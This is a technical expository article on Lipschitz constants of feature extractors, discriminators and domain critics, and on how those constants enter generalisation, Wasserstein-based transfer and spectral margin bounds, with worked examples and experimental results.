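# Lipschitz constants of feature extractors and discriminators in generalisation and transfer bounds

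## Lipschitz constants and the two kinds of bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 3, then moving its input by one unit from any point moves its output by at most three units. For a neural network, the constant measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input.

The Lipschitz constant also appears in theorems that limit how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. The new examples may come from the same distribution as the training examples or from a different one, as when a classifier trained on book reviews has to judge reviews of kitchen appliances. When the distributions differ, the one that supplies the labelled training data is called the source, and the one on which the classifier has to work is called the target. In many of these theorems the limit rises with the network's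 Lipschitz constant, so a smaller constant gives a stronger guarantee if nothing else changes. Only experiments can settle whether it also gives a better network.

### A ratio between two distances

The definition needs a function f, a way of measuring distance between inputs, and a way of measuring distance between outputs. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest value, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′, of the ratio

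distance from f(x) to f(x′) ÷ distance from x to x′.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that the ratio of output distance to input distance never exceeds. The ratio may approach this number without reaching it. Some functions have no finite constant. For example, x² gets steeper without limit over the real numbers.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the distances chosen for inputs and outputs. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) allows any norm, that is, any standard measure of a vector's length, for either distance. For example, with ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between inputs, the function s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ has constant √2, about 1.41, and is steepest in the direction where both coordinates increase equally. The constant is 1 if the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute changes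 in the two coordinates, and 2 if it is the larger of the two.

The gap widens with more coordinates. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) examines image classifiers that take 150,528 numbers per picture. A function that added up all those numbers would have a constant of about 388, 1 or 150,528, depending on which of the three distances one used. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its distances is therefore incomplete, and this matters most when the input is not a list of numbers. *Graph Domain Adaptation via Theory-Grounded Spectral Regularization* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose inputs are graphs, where a distance between graphs must be chosen before a constant can be defined.

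### From single layers to whole networks

A network is a chain of simpler functions, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. If f has constant C_f and g has constant C_g, then g(f(x)) has a constant of at most C_g·C_f, because moving x by one unit moves f(x) by at most C_f units, and each of those units moves the output of g by at most C_g. This requires both constants to use the same distance on the outputs of f.

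The product C_f C_g is only an upper bound on the combined function's constant. Suppose f multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and leaves the second alone, and g reads off only the second. Then C_f is 10 and C_g is 1, but the combined function has a constant of 1 because g ignores the direction that f stretches. The bound is tight only if each layer's worst direction lines up with the next one's, which need not happen in a trained network.

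A simple network consists mostly of linear layers with activation functions between them. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. The added vector shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, called the matrix's spectral norm. A matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other has a spectral norm of 3. The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is either 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. For a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's constant.

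Small errors in the factors grow quickly in such a product. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan show that the sigmoid, an older activation function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a constant of 1/4, where earlier work had put it at 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that correction alone lowers the product by a factor of about a million.

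The Lipschitz constant can also be obtained from the Jacobian of the whole function instead of layer by layer. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of the function's slopes there, one for each pair of input and output coordinates, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function near that point. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) states that the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any point. Luo and colleagues add the condition that the set of inputs must be convex, so that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the set. Without this condition the result can fail, as it does for a function that equals 0 on one region and 1 on a separate region. Its slope is zero everywhere on both, but the ratio of output distance to input distance is positive for two points in different regions.

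A ReLU network fits this picture because it is piecewise linear. Its Jacobian is constant on each piece, and *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) describes the Lipschitz constant of the whole network as the largest of the constants on the pieces. The slope is undefined where pieces meet, and software can return a wrong value there. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function using two ReLUs, and PyTorch's automatic differentiation gives its slope at zero as 2 instead of 1. They also prove that almost no setting of the weights produces this fault.

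The constant so far has been global, covering every possible input, including ones that no user will ever supply. A local constant covers only a chosen set of inputs, such as a small neighbourhood of one picture or the region where the data lie, and never exceeds the global one. For example, x² has a local constant of 2 between −1 and 1 but no global constant. Self-attention, the central operation in transformers (the networks behind current language models), also has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs, but Luo and colleagues report that this constant grows with the size of the input and the length of the text, so no finite constant covers all inputs.

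Khromov and Singh compared the different numbers on a problem small enough to check by brute force. They trained a ReLU network to sort points on a square into three classes until it classified every training point correctly.

| How they estimated the constant | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points spread over the square | 144.2 |
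| Product over the layers | 389.1 |

The estimate from the training points came close to the brute-force figure because the function changes fastest near the boundary between classes, where the training points lie. Sampled estimates are only lower bounds, since the function may be steeper between the samples. A guarantee remains valid if it uses an overestimate of the true constant but may fail with an underestimate, so sampled estimates can't safely replace upper bounds, even though they are often more realistic. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks.

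### Feature extractor, discriminator and domain critic

Transfer theorems usually split a network into a feature extractor f, which maps an input to a vector of features, and a discriminator g, which predicts the label from those features. You et al. write the network as g∘f, where g returns the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes. If f and g have Lipschitz constants C_f and C_g, their composition has a Lipschitz constant of at most C_f·C_g. Where to split the network is partly a matter of convenience, and moving a layer from one part to the other changes both constants.

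The word "discriminator" has another meaning in much of the literature. In *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018) train a discriminator that predicts labels, as above, and a separate network called the domain critic. The critic scores the features of each source and target example, and the gap between the average scores estimates the distance between the two sets of features. In generative adversarial networks, however, the discriminator is the network that tries to tell real data from artificial data produced by another network. The title *Reusing the Task-specific Classifier as a Discriminator* (2022) also uses "classifier" and "discriminator" for different things.

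The word "discriminator" can mislead readers here because it refers to two networks with different Lipschitz requirements. When Jordan and Dimakis remark that a Wasserstein GAN needs a discriminator with a bounded Lipschitz constant, they mean the network that Shen and colleagues call a critic. The critic's Lipschitz constant must stay within a fixed limit, normally 1, or its scores do not measure a distance. The constant C_g of a label-predicting discriminator can take any value, but a large value makes the guarantee weaker.

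### Risk, and guarantees for one distribution

A model's risk on a distribution is its expected error, the average difference between its prediction and the true label over all the data the distribution could produce. We cannot compute the risk directly because we do not have all that data, but we can compute the average error on the training sample. A generalisation bound limits how far the risk can exceed this training error when new data come from the same distribution as the sample.

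Luo and colleagues give a standard form of such a bound. For m training examples and an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ training error + 2·L·(Rademacher complexity) + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2m),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the function that scores the errors. The last term is the price of having only a sample. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5 per cent it comes to about 0.04. The middle term depends on the family of models from which training picks one. Imagine giving each training example a random label by tossing a coin. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the family can match the coin tosses. A family that can fit pure noise can also fit accidents of the training sample. Functions with small Lipschitz constants are worse at this, since they cannot jump from one label to the opposite label between two neighbouring points, and so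 the complexity falls with the constant.

This intuition is sound, but the bound's usefulness depends on the details. The simplest explicit estimate in the review is √2 times the Lipschitz constant times the size of the largest input in the sample. This estimate does not depend on the sample size m, so the resulting bound does not shrink as data accumulate and cannot be used to explain why more data help.

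### Covariate shift and the distance between distributions

All of this assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution. Existing generalisation theory depends crucially on that assumption, and domain adaptation deals with the cases where it fails (*Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, 2025). A transfer bound limits the risk on the target distribution in terms of the risk on the source distribution.

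Such a limit requires some link between source and target. The usual link is covariate shift, which means that the inputs are distributed differently in source and target, but the same input has the same label in both. Reviews of books and of kettles use different words in different proportions, which fits the assumption. But "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a kettle, so the assumption would fail for a review consisting only of that word, because its label would depend on the domain. The assumption can also hold for inputs and fail for features, because a feature extractor may map two inputs with different labels to the same vector.

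The theorems also use a measure of how different the two input distributions are. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving probability mass is the amount moved times the distance. Suppose the only possible inputs are the numbers 0 and 10. The source has 70 per cent of its mass at 0 and 30 per cent at 10, and the target has 40 per cent at 0 and 60 per cent at 10. The least work comes from moving 0.3 of the mass a distance of 10, so W1 is 3.

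A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives an equivalent description of W1, known as the dual form. W1 is the largest gap between a function's average over the source and its average over the target, among all functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the example, the function that returns its input unchanged has an average of 3 on the source and 6 on the target, a gap of 3. No other allowed function does better, because its values at 0 and at 10 can differ by at most 10, and only 0.3 of the mass moves. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the dual form fails without the limit on the constant, because a function could then give arbitrarily high scores to one distribution and arbitrarily low ones to the other. The domain critic of Shen and colleagues is a network trained to find the function with the largest gap.

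Transport also shows why a slowly changing function has similar averages over two nearby distributions. The optimal plan pairs source mass with target mass so that paired points are W1 apart on average. If the function has Lipschitz constant C, its values at two paired points differ by at most C times the distance between them, so its averages over the two distributions differ by at most C·W1. In the example above, a constant of 0.02 limits this difference to 0.06. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) applies this reasoning to risk, treating inputs and labels together as the mass to be moved.

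W1 and the Lipschitz constant both depend on how distance between inputs is measured, so both must use the same distance. Making every distance 100 times larger doesn't change their product, because W1 becomes 100 times larger and the constant 100 times smaller. Switching to a different type of distance can change the product. Suppose the target is the source with every first coordinate raised by 1. The average of s = x₁ + x₂ then rises by exactly 1. W1 is 1 under all three distances, but the Lipschitz constants are 1.41, 1 and 2, so the bound is exact under the second distance and twice the true change under the third.

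You and colleagues put the pieces together in the following bound, shown here without the terms for a limited sample:

target risk ≤ source risk + 2·C_f·C_g·W1 + ω.

The middle term, 2·C_f·C_g·W1, is the transfer term. The factor 2 appears because the proof has to allow for variation in both the model and the function it is compared with. The joint error ω is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any model within the limits C_f and C_g can reach. If C_f is 2, C_g is 0.5 and W1 is 0.1, the transfer term is 0.2, which is a meaningful limit on an error between 0 and 1. If the product of the constants is 10 instead of 1, the transfer term is 2 and the bound no longer limits the error.

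Shrinking the constants towards zero does not make the bound useful, because ω depends on them too. At zero, the only models left give the same prediction for every input. If each domain has two equally common classes, such a model has a risk of 0.5 on both the source and the target, so ω is 1. The transfer term is then zero, but the source risk and ω bring the bound to 1.5.

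## A Wasserstein bound for text and image classifiers

Shen et al. proved a transfer bound for ordinary classifiers before You et al. stated a similar one for graph networks. Shen et al. used their bound to support a training method that makes source and target features resemble each other.

Their theorem concerns tasks with two classes. A model h gives every input x a score h(x) between 0 and 1, and a function y(x) gives the true label, which is the same in source and target. The risk is the average of |h(x) − y(x)|. If every allowed model is K-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most K, then each of them satisfies

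target risk ≤ source risk + 2·K·W1 + ω,

where W1 is the distance between the source and target inputs, and ω is the joint error of the allowed models.

### Proving the bound

The proof starts with the disagreement between two allowed models h and h′, which is D(x) = |h(x) − h′(x)|. For any two inputs x and z, the triangle inequality gives

|h(x) − h′(x)| ≤ |h(x) − h(z)| + |h(z) − h′(z)| + |h′(z) − h′(x)|.

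The middle term on the right is D(z). Each of the other two is at most K times the distance from x to z, because both models are K-Lipschitz. So D(x) exceeds D(z) by at most 2K times that distance. The same holds with x and z swapped, so D is 2K-Lipschitz. The factor of 2 is necessary because one model may rise at rate K where the other falls at rate K.

The average of a 2K-Lipschitz function over the source differs from its average over the target by at most 2·K·W1, by the dual form of W1. The average disagreement between the two models is therefore at most 2·K·W1 higher on the target than on the source.

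The true labels come in last. Let h* be the allowed model with the smallest sum of source and target risk, so that this sum is ω. On the target, the gap between h and the label is at most the gap between h and h* plus the gap between h* and the label. Hence

target risk of h ≤ target disagreement of h and h* + target risk of h*.

The target disagreement is at most the source disagreement plus 2·K·W1. The source disagreement is at most the source risk of h plus that of h*, again by the triangle inequality. The source and target risks of h* add up to ω, and the theorem follows.

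The argument involves no comparison of the two domains' labels. Shen and colleagues assume a common labelling function, but the inequality also holds without one, since any conflict between source and target labels makes ω larger. The larger ω may make the bound too weak to use.

The theorem bounds the risk, which is the average gap between score and label, rather than the error rate. If labels are 0 or 1 and the classifier rounds its score, every wrong answer has a gap of at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the risk. A bound of 0.2 on the risk therefore still allows up to 40 per cent of answers to be wrong.

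### Where the constant went in an earlier bound

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, had already proved a bound with W1 in it but no Lipschitz constant:

target risk ≤ source risk + W1 + ω.

They could leave out the constant because they made different assumptions. They measure the distance between inputs with a kernel, a similarity function that in effect maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a very high-dimensional space. The distance between x and z is the length of φ(x) − φ(z). They also require the loss, as a function of the input, to be the inner product of φ(x) with a fixed vector of length at most 1.

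When the input changes from x to z, such a loss changes by at most the length of the fixed vector times the length of φ(x) − φ(z). The vector's length is thus an upper bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant for the kernel distance. Redko and colleagues assume this length is at most 1; if it were at most M, the transfer term would be M·W1. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) restates the result under the same conditions and bounds the difference between the two risks in both directions.

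Shen and colleagues' assumption suits neural networks better, because linear layers and the usual activation functions all have finite Lipschitz constants, whereas a trained network need not lie in the unit ball of any particular kernel space. Their claim that K "will not be too large" because training penalises large weights has less support. They give no value for K, and Khromov and Singh's small classifier of points on a square had a constant of at least 144. With K at 144, the transfer term exceeds 1 once W1 exceeds 0.0035.

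### From inputs to features

A network has the form h(x) = g(f(x)), so the product C_f·C_g can replace K, and the transfer term becomes 2·C_f·C_g·W1. Shen and colleagues' training method, however, works on the distance between source and target features, which a short argument links to the distance between inputs.

Take the cheapest plan for moving the source inputs onto the target inputs. Whenever the plan moves mass from x to z, move the same mass from f(x) to f(z). This turns the source features into the target features, and each move is at most C_f times as long as before. The cheapest plan for the features costs no more than this one, so

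W1 between features ≤ C_f · W1 between inputs.

The proof of the theorem works just as well with features as the inputs and g as the model. It then gives

target risk ≤ source risk + 2·C_g·(W1 between features) + ω_f,

where ω_f is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any discriminator with constant at most C_g can reach on top of this particular f. The transfer term here is never larger than 2·C_f·C_g·W1, and it can be much smaller if f discards whatever distinguishes the domains. The joint error moves the other way. ω allows a free choice of both f and g, as in the definition that *Dual-branch Graph Domain Adaptation for Cross-scenario Multi-modal Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses, while ω_f allows a choice of g alone. So ω_f is never smaller than ω, and a feature extractor can lower the transfer term by raising the joint error.

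Rescaling the features does not improve either version of the bound. Suppose f′ divides the output of f by 10, and g′ multiplies its input by 10 before applying g. The network still computes the same function. C_f falls and C_g rises by a factor of 10, so their product stays the same. W1 between features also falls by a factor of 10, which cancels the rise in C_g. A small distance between features is therefore no evidence of good transfer unless C_g is also known.

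### A one-dimensional example

A simple example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the target inputs are uniform on the same interval shifted right by s, and the true label is y(x) = min(x, 1). An optimal transport plan moves every point a distance s, so W1 = s.

With s = 0.2 and K = 1, the label function is an allowed model because it is 1-Lipschitz. It has no error on either domain, so the source risk and ω are both zero. The bound is therefore the transfer term alone, 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4.

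With K = 0.25, the transfer term falls to 0.1, but no allowed model can rise as fast as the labels. The best one on the source is the line 0.375 + 0.25x, which meets the labels at x = 0.5. Its error at x is 0.75·|x − 0.5|, which averages 0.1875. The single model with the lowest combined risk on both domains is the line 0.45 + 0.25x, which meets the labels at x = 0.6, with half of the combined data on each side. Its source risk is 0.195 and its target risk is 0.175, so ω is 0.37. The bound is 0.1875 + 0.1 + 0.37, or about 0.66.

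| Shift s | K | Source risk | Transfer term | ω | Bound | True target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

At s = 0.5, the bound for K = 1 reaches 1.0, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. K = 0 allows only constant predictions. The best constant on the source is 0.5, with a source risk of 0.25. The best constant for both domains together is 0.75, which gives ω = 0.5. The bound is then 0.75, the lowest for any K at this shift. Choosing K to minimise the bound would therefore select a constant predictor with a target risk of 0.38 over a model that makes no errors.

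The same trade-off appears in a variant of the bound without ω. If the true label function has a known Lipschitz constant L, then |h − y| has a constant of at most K + L, and the duality argument gives target risk ≤ source risk + (K + L)·W1. In the example, L is 1, and lowering K from 1 by t raises the best source risk by t/4 and lowers the transfer term by t·s, so it tightens this bound only if s is above 0.25. For real networks, neither L nor the increase in source risk is known in advance, so the effect of lowering K has to be measured in experiments such as those on fine-tuning.

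Gradual domain adaptation replaces one large shift with a series of small ones through intermediate, unlabelled domains. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the change in risk at each step by ρ·√(R² + 1) times the Wasserstein distance, where ρ and R are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classifier. The bound in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) also grows with the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classifier, so they still need to be controlled when the steps are small.

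### Training with a domain critic

Shen and colleagues' method tries to make the first two terms of the feature version small at once. It adds a domain critic to the usual feature extractor and discriminator. Each round of training uses 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target examples, and has three parts:

1. Five updates to the critic increase the gap between its average score on source features and its average score on target features, minus a penalty that keeps its Lipschitz constant near 1.
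2. One update to the discriminator reduces its classification loss on the source labels.
3. One update to the feature extractor reduces the same classification loss plus a multiple of the critic's gap.

The critic's gap approximates W1, so the last update draws the two sets of features together while keeping them useful for the task. Without the classification loss, the feature extractor could bring W1 to zero by mapping every input to the same point.

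An older approach, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a classifier to tell the two domains apart and a feature extractor to make them hard to tell apart. When the domains are far apart, the classifier soon becomes nearly perfect and its output barely changes with small changes in the features, so the feature extractor gets almost no gradient. W1 still decreases as the features of the two domains move closer, however far apart they start.

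The first Wasserstein GANs bounded the critic's Lipschitz constant by clipping every weight to a fixed range, which left much of the network's capacity unused and made training unstable. Shen and colleagues use the gradient penalty instead. They compute the norm of the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the features at a chosen point, and subtract 10·(norm − 1)² from the objective that the critic maximises.

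The formula penalises slopes below 1 as well as above it because of the shape of the best critic, which Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) describe in detail in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* If the optimal transport plan moves mass from x to z, the best critic's scores at x and z differ by exactly the distance between x and z. A function whose slope never exceeds 1 can only achieve this by changing at rate 1 all the way along the line from x to z. But the optimal plan isn't known beforehand, so the penalty applies at the source features, at the target features, and at random points on lines between randomly paired source and target features. The best critic may have a slope below 1 at some of these points. The penalty is also not a hard limit, so it does not guarantee that the critic is 1-Lipschitz anywhere.

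### How far to trust the estimated distance

Computing the bound requires estimating W1 between two distributions from samples. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, find that the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d) for data that fill d dimensions. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many points, or 8 times as many in three dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. Kunkel and Trabs (2024), in *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs*, similarly find that the statistical error of a generative network depends on the dimension of its random input, not that of the images it produces.

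The Wasserstein distance can be hard to estimate from samples even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) cite estimates of about 20 for the intrinsic dimension of two common image collections. They drew pairs of samples from a single bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions, so the true distance was zero. Even with 10,000 points per sample, the measured distance was far from zero. They extrapolated that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

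Redko and colleagues' finite-sample version of the bound also depends on the dimension, because it holds only for samples above a size that depends on the dimension. With 20 dimensions and a failure probability of 5 per cent, each sample must have more than a constant times 20²² points, where 20²² is about 4 × 10²⁸. Above the required size, the bound's correction terms shrink like one over the square root of the sample size in any dimension.

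The critic also introduces error. Stanczuk and colleagues used two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs each, which let them compute W1 exactly as 41.21. They then trained a critic with a gradient penalty on the same sets for 300,000 updates, far more than it would normally get, and divided its gap by the steepest slope they found. The resulting estimate was about a tenth of the exact value, and it stayed far off across a range of settings for the penalty, batch size, learning rate and architecture. In a two-dimensional test, the true distance at the end of training was still 6.92 times the critic's estimate, so high dimension was not the only cause.

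W1 between two samples is, on average, at least as large as W1 between their underlying distributions, so using it gives a bound that is too loose but usually still valid. A critic that satisfies the Lipschitz limit gives an estimate no larger than W1, because W1 is the largest difference in mean output between the two distributions that any such function can reach. A bound that uses the critic's estimate may therefore be lower than the true target risk.

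A critic whose slope exceeds 1 can overestimate W1. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, analyse a penalty on slopes above 1 only. They prove that even perfect training then gives a value above W1 whenever the two distributions differ, and that the excess shrinks at best in proportion to one over the penalty weight. The value equals the cost of a different transport problem, in which moving mass through a crowded region costs more. Shen and colleagues' penalty also penalises slopes below 1, so its optimal value cannot be higher than theirs, but it has no exact formula of this kind.

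Korotin and colleagues compared the main methods on pairs of distributions with known W1, in up to 128 dimensions and on images. All the methods estimated W1 inaccurately, some too high and some too low, usually by a wide margin. The direction of the critic's gradient, along which its score rises fastest, was much more accurate. On pairs of face images, the gradient-penalty critic's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The feature extractor's updates use only this gradient, not the size of the gap, so Shen and colleagues' training can bring the features closer even though the gap is a poor estimate of how close they are.

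*How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) reports that the c-transform estimates the distance between batches much more accurately than clipping or the gradient penalty. This method derives a second scoring function from the first so that the pair satisfies the constraint by construction. But the distance between batches still has the sampling error described above, because a batch is a small sample.

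### Results on reviews and photographs

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two collections. The Amazon collection has 2,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, in each of four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances). The Office-Caltech collection has photographs of ten kinds of object from four domains, which an existing network had already converted into features. Each collection gives 12 pairs of source and target domains. The comparison included DANN and two methods that match summary statistics. MMD compares averages in a kernel space, and CORAL compares how the features vary together.

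| Method | Amazon reviews, average accuracy | Office-Caltech, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 77.84% | 85.44% |
| DANN | 80.74% | 87.67% |
| MMD | 81.22% | 92.03% |
| CORAL | 82.16% | 90.76% |
| Shen and colleagues | 82.43% | 92.74% |

The gains over training on the source alone are large, at 4.6 and 7.3 percentage points, but the lead over the best competitor is only 0.27 points on the reviews and 0.71 on the photographs. One of the photograph domains has just 157 images, so a single image there counts for at least 0.6 points.

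For every method, Shen and colleagues searched over a grid of settings and reported the best result. This treats the methods alike, but a user with no target labels could not choose settings this way, so all the adaptation figures are probably optimistic. The experiments also do not test the bound, because Shen and colleagues did not limit C_g or compare the bound with the observed errors. We therefore cannot tell from the accuracies whether a smaller transfer term improved them. The theorem covers two classes, but the photographs have ten.

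### Matching features with opposite labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that a network can meet both of the method's goals, matching features and a small source error, and still fail on the target. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. The rule that assigns 1 to inputs between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is correct for both domains.

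The feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the W1 distance between them is zero. But source features above 1/2 have label 1 and the rest have label 0, while the target labels are the reverse. Any classifier's source and target errors therefore sum to 1, so a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target example.

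A limit on C_f does not exclude this feature extractor, because it is 1-Lipschitz on the data. It preserves the distance between two inputs from the same domain. If x is a source input and z a target input, their distance z − x lies between 1 and 3, and the distance between their features is |z − x − 2|, which is at most 1 and so never more than z − x. The feature extractor also extends to the whole line with the same constant if it has slope −1 between 0 and 1.

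The bound still holds, and the failure comes from the joint error ω. On the original inputs, ω is zero if any rule is allowed, and 1/(2K) for K-Lipschitz scores with K at least 1. On the features, ω is 1 for every C_g, because the distances from any score between 0 and 1 to the labels 0 and 1 add up to 1. With the transfer term and source risk both zero, the feature version bounds the target risk by 1.

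Computing W1 on the inputs instead does not make the bound informative for any K, although an almost perfect classifier exists. W1 between the two input intervals is 2, so the transfer term is 4K, which is at least 1 when K is 1/4 or more. When K is smaller, the model is too flat to fit the labels, so the source risk is above 0.43 and ω alone is above 0.87.

The problem cannot be detected during training, because neither ω nor ω_f can be computed without target labels. If the target labels in the example were swapped, the same features would allow a perfect classifier, but the data available in training would be identical. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that where the source and target inputs do not overlap, adaptation is impossible without further assumptions, and learning matched features may add an error that nobody can observe.

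Zhao and colleagues also identified a common situation in which matching features must do harm, when the share of positive examples differs between the domains. Suppose it is 50 per cent in the source and 90 per cent in the target. If the features match exactly, any classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both domains. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between the share it predicts as positive and the true share. The two gaps add up to at least 0.4, so the two error rates do too. Their theorem uses a different measure of distance between distributions and gives a weaker bound, about 0.07, but it also covers features that match only partly.

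Their experiments with DANN on handwritten digits and digits from photographs of house numbers, where the classes occur with different frequencies, fit this account. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The Amazon reviews have balanced classes, so this problem does not arise there, which may partly explain why matching features worked well on them.

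One response, from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), is to require that source and target features have the same distribution within each class rather than overall. A perfect classifier can satisfy this condition even when the class frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues' feature extractor violates it, because features with label 1 lie above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. The condition is not sufficient by itself, since a constant feature also satisfies it. Checking it requires target labels or a good guess at them.

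*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) adds that when class frequencies differ between source and target, no useful feature extractor can match the two sets of features both overall and within each class. It proposes matching them within each class and reweighting the source examples. If half of the source examples and 90 per cent of the target examples are positive, each positive source example would count 1.8 times and each negative one 0.2 times. The weights depend on the target's class frequencies, which a user without target labels has to estimate.

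## A margin bound for networks tested on the same distribution

When new data come from the same distribution as the training data, W1 is zero, so only the gap between risk and training error needs to be bounded. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a widely cited bound on this gap in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*.

Large networks can fit training data perfectly even when the labels are random, so counting the labellings a network could fit cannot explain why some networks do well on new data. That count is the same for a network that has learned to recognise cats and one that has memorised random labels. Bartlett and colleagues wanted a quantity that distinguishes the two, and chose the network's Lipschitz constant divided by its margins.

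### Margins and their scale

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the highest-scoring class. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", its margin is 3. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 and changes no prediction, so margins are meaningless without a scale. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using raw margins would therefore be invalid, since rescaling could make it arbitrarily small for any network that fits its training data.

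Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant removes the effect of rescaling the scores. If the scores have constant C, the margin has a constant of at most 2C, so an example with margin 3 and C = 1.5 keeps its label as long as its input moves by less than 1. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the margin to 30 and C to 15, but the distance is still 1. For a linear classifier, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector measures the distance to the boundary between two classes, which *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) calls the geometric margin. For a deep network, the ratio gives only a distance within which the label cannot change.

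Margins track sensitivity to noise in practice. When Bartlett and colleagues added noise to the 100 lowest-margin images in a standard dataset, 5.86 per cent of the labels flipped. The same noise flipped 0.04 per cent of the labels for high-margin images.

### The formula

Suppose a network has N layers, and layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix A_i and then applies an activation function with Lipschitz constant ρ_i. Let s_i be the spectral norm of A_i. Choose a reference matrix M_i for each layer before seeing the data, and let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the rows of A_i − M_i. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

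error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln(w) / (γ·m) + √(ln(1/δ) / m) ),

R = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ · … · ρ_N s_N) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_N/s_N)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The remaining symbols are as follows.

- γ is a margin threshold that one may choose after training. A larger γ shrinks the second term but counts more training examples as failures.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ is B·√m, and the main term shrinks like 1/√m as data accumulate, provided R and γ stay the same.
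- w is the largest number of coordinates in the input or in any layer's output.
- Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.
- R is the network's spectral complexity.

The first factor of R, which Bartlett and colleagues call the network's Lipschitz constant, is the upper bound on that constant from the product rule. The product is loose partly because it ignores the limited slopes of the ReLU, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The constants ρ_i can also make it looser. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, has a constant of up to 3 if every value appears in nine overlapping patches.

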